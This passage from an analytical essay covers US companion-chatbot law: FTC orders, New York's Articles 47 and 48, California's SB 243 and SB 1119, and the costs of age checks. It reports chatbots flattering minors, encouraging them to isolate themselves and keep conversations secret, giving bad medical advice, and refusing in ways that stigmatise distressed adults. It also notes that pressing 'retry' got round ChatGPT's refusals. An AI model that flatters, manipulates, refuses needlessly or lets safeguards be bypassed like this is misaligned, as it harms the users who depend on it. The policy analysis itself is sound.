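In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they tested and monitored the effects of companion chatbots on children. The companies included Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company. The orders were legally binding but did not allege that the companies had broken the law.

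A year later the FTC confirmed that it was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) links that investigation to increasingly autonomous systems, not companion chatbots. According to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, the agency has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues false claims about them. If so, it is more likely to act against a company that advertised a dangerous chatbot as safe than against one that made no claims about safety.

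States moved faster than Congress. New York's first AI companion law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Operators must have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* explains that operators must also tell users at the start, and then at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, also requires disclosures and suicide protocols, and operators must remind known minors every three hours to take a break.

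The protocols deal with a real danger, but the reminders probably do little to reduce dependence. Character.AI's active users spent an average of two hours a day on the app, so many would never reach the third hour. Replika's users already knew that their companions were software. Eugene Torres would have received several reminders a day if the law had applied to him, but being told that he was talking to a machine would not have contradicted his belief that reality was a simulation.

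Lawmakers soon proposed many more bills. Early in 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and three federal proposals. Eichen and Leong (2026) reported in *Chatbot laws* that 11 states had passed laws by June. A U.S. House committee approved a package that included mental health safeguards and breaks after three hours of uninterrupted use, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

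Oregon and Washington enacted companion chatbot laws in March that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Both let individuals sue companies directly. They also go beyond disclosures and regulate chatbot design, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. California and New York went further in that direction in the autumn.

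### Adam's Law and New York's ban

California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Adam Raine's mother, Maria, had testified for it, according to the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026). On 28 October, New York's governor signed a second companion law, Article 48, which uses a different method from California's.

| | California, SB 1119 | New York, Article 48 |
|---|---|---|
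| Main method | Risk assessment, safety policy, independent audits | Ban on 12 "unsafe" features |
| If a user's age is unknown | Child protections apply | The ban applies |
| Who can sue | Public prosecutors, or a child who suffered harm (or a parent) | The attorney general |
| Main duties begin | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

The California law requires a company that lets children use its chatbot to assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed version. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) says these include severe psychological harm. The definition of a companion chatbot depends on what the system can do, so the law probably covers some general chatbots too. Persistent memory and push notifications must be off by default for children. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that remembering details about a user created "the potential for over-reliance and dependence" (quoted in AllSides,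 2024). The governor also signed bills that limit chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

SB 1119 should make it much harder for a company to launch a chatbot for teenagers without testing it for psychological harm. In terms of the five stages, it requires measurement before release. The company must document a risk and describe how it reduced it, but it doesn't necessarily have to pass a test, so a poor result may not stop the launch. Auditors must certify their findings under penalty of perjury, but any audit report that the attorney general obtains stays confidential, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). Parents will have to rely mostly on the safety policy the company publishes.

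The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) prohibits a chatbot from using "flattery or sycophancy" with a minor, claiming to be alive or to have a relationship with them, or encouraging them to isolate themselves or keep the conversations secret. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. The attorney general must also run a website for complaints, which could bring cases to light before newspapers report them.

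The law firm Fox Rothschild described New York as the first state to ban such features outright for minors. The act made sycophancy a legal offence 18 months after it was the subject of a joke about a cereal cafe. The act does not define sycophancy, and Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, asked where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

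The act's bans on flattery and personal opinions create a serious problem for developers. "Good question" might count as flattery, and a chatbot that tells a pupil it finds the second paragraph of an essay weak might be expressing a personal opinion. Developers could avoid both by making replies colder and more generic, but generic replies can also leave distressed people feeling worse.

One of the bans could weaken a safeguard against suicide. A chatbot talking with a minor may not use information about health, wellbeing or personal matters that the minor shared in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. The ban is presumably meant to stop companion chatbots from exploiting this information. But OpenAI's safety system for Astra combines warning signs from several conversations. Read literally, the act could stop a chatbot from taking into account that a teenager had mentioned suicide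 the previous evening. The attorney general can issue rules, and a safety exception would solve this problem.

### Age checks, privacy and adults

Protections for children require companies to know which users are children. Under California's law, the phone or computer will often send the app an age bracket, which is only as accurate as the age somebody entered when setting up the device. For websites, another state's draft rules would allow facial analysis, identity documents and cryptographic methods that confirm only that a person is old enough. Both states reject a user's unsupported claim to be an adult, which closes the simplest loophole, one the Italian regulator had found in Replika's age check.

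Age checks create privacy risks. New York requires companies to offer more than one way to verify age, including one that either does not use a government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and to delete the data after the check (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). People who use AI companions have more reason than most to care, since a name attached to an account could link them to very intimate conversations. One person interviewed by Eom and colleagues supported age limits but objected to OpenAI's plan to use an outside identity-checking company. Another, who worked with teenagers, doubted that age checks would work as a safety measure.

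Software that estimates age will also misclassify some adults. Suppose one user in ten is under 18, and the software correctly flags 90% of these minors but also flags 5% of adults. Of every 1,000 users, it would flag 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the people it restricted would be adults. With 800 million users, it would restrict 36 million adults. These error rates are hypothetical, but unless a company improves the software, it can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Adults could get the restrictions lifted by proving their age, but that brings back the privacy problem.

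The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft of Article 48 would cover tutoring software, accessibility tools and coding assistants that pose none of the dangers of companion chatbots. The final version exempts customer service bots, internal business tools and some research and technical assistants, if those assistants can't discuss anything else. It still covers most general chatbots. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a group representing startups objected to the cost of a companion chatbot bill, while a children's advocacy institute thought the bill was too weak.

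These laws protect adults much less than they protect children. Torres, Bowen Wan and most of the Replika users who grieved in 2023 were adults. New York's and California's earlier laws give adults disclosures and a suicide protocol, but these would not have addressed bad advice about epilepsy medication. There is a good reason to treat adults differently, because they have a stronger claim to choose their own company and accept the risks, but that argument is weaker for someone who is losing touch with reality.

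Safety measures for adults can also do harm. The ChatGPT user who felt stigmatised by a sudden change of tone compared it to a punishment and filed a disability discrimination complaint against OpenAI. The user said that more than a month later the company had not replied. Another interviewee thought the restrictions were mostly for show, because pressing "retry" four or five times often produced an answer that ChatGPT had refused to give. If both accounts are typical, the safeguards can upset people who are only describing a feeling, and they barely hinder anyone determined to get round them.
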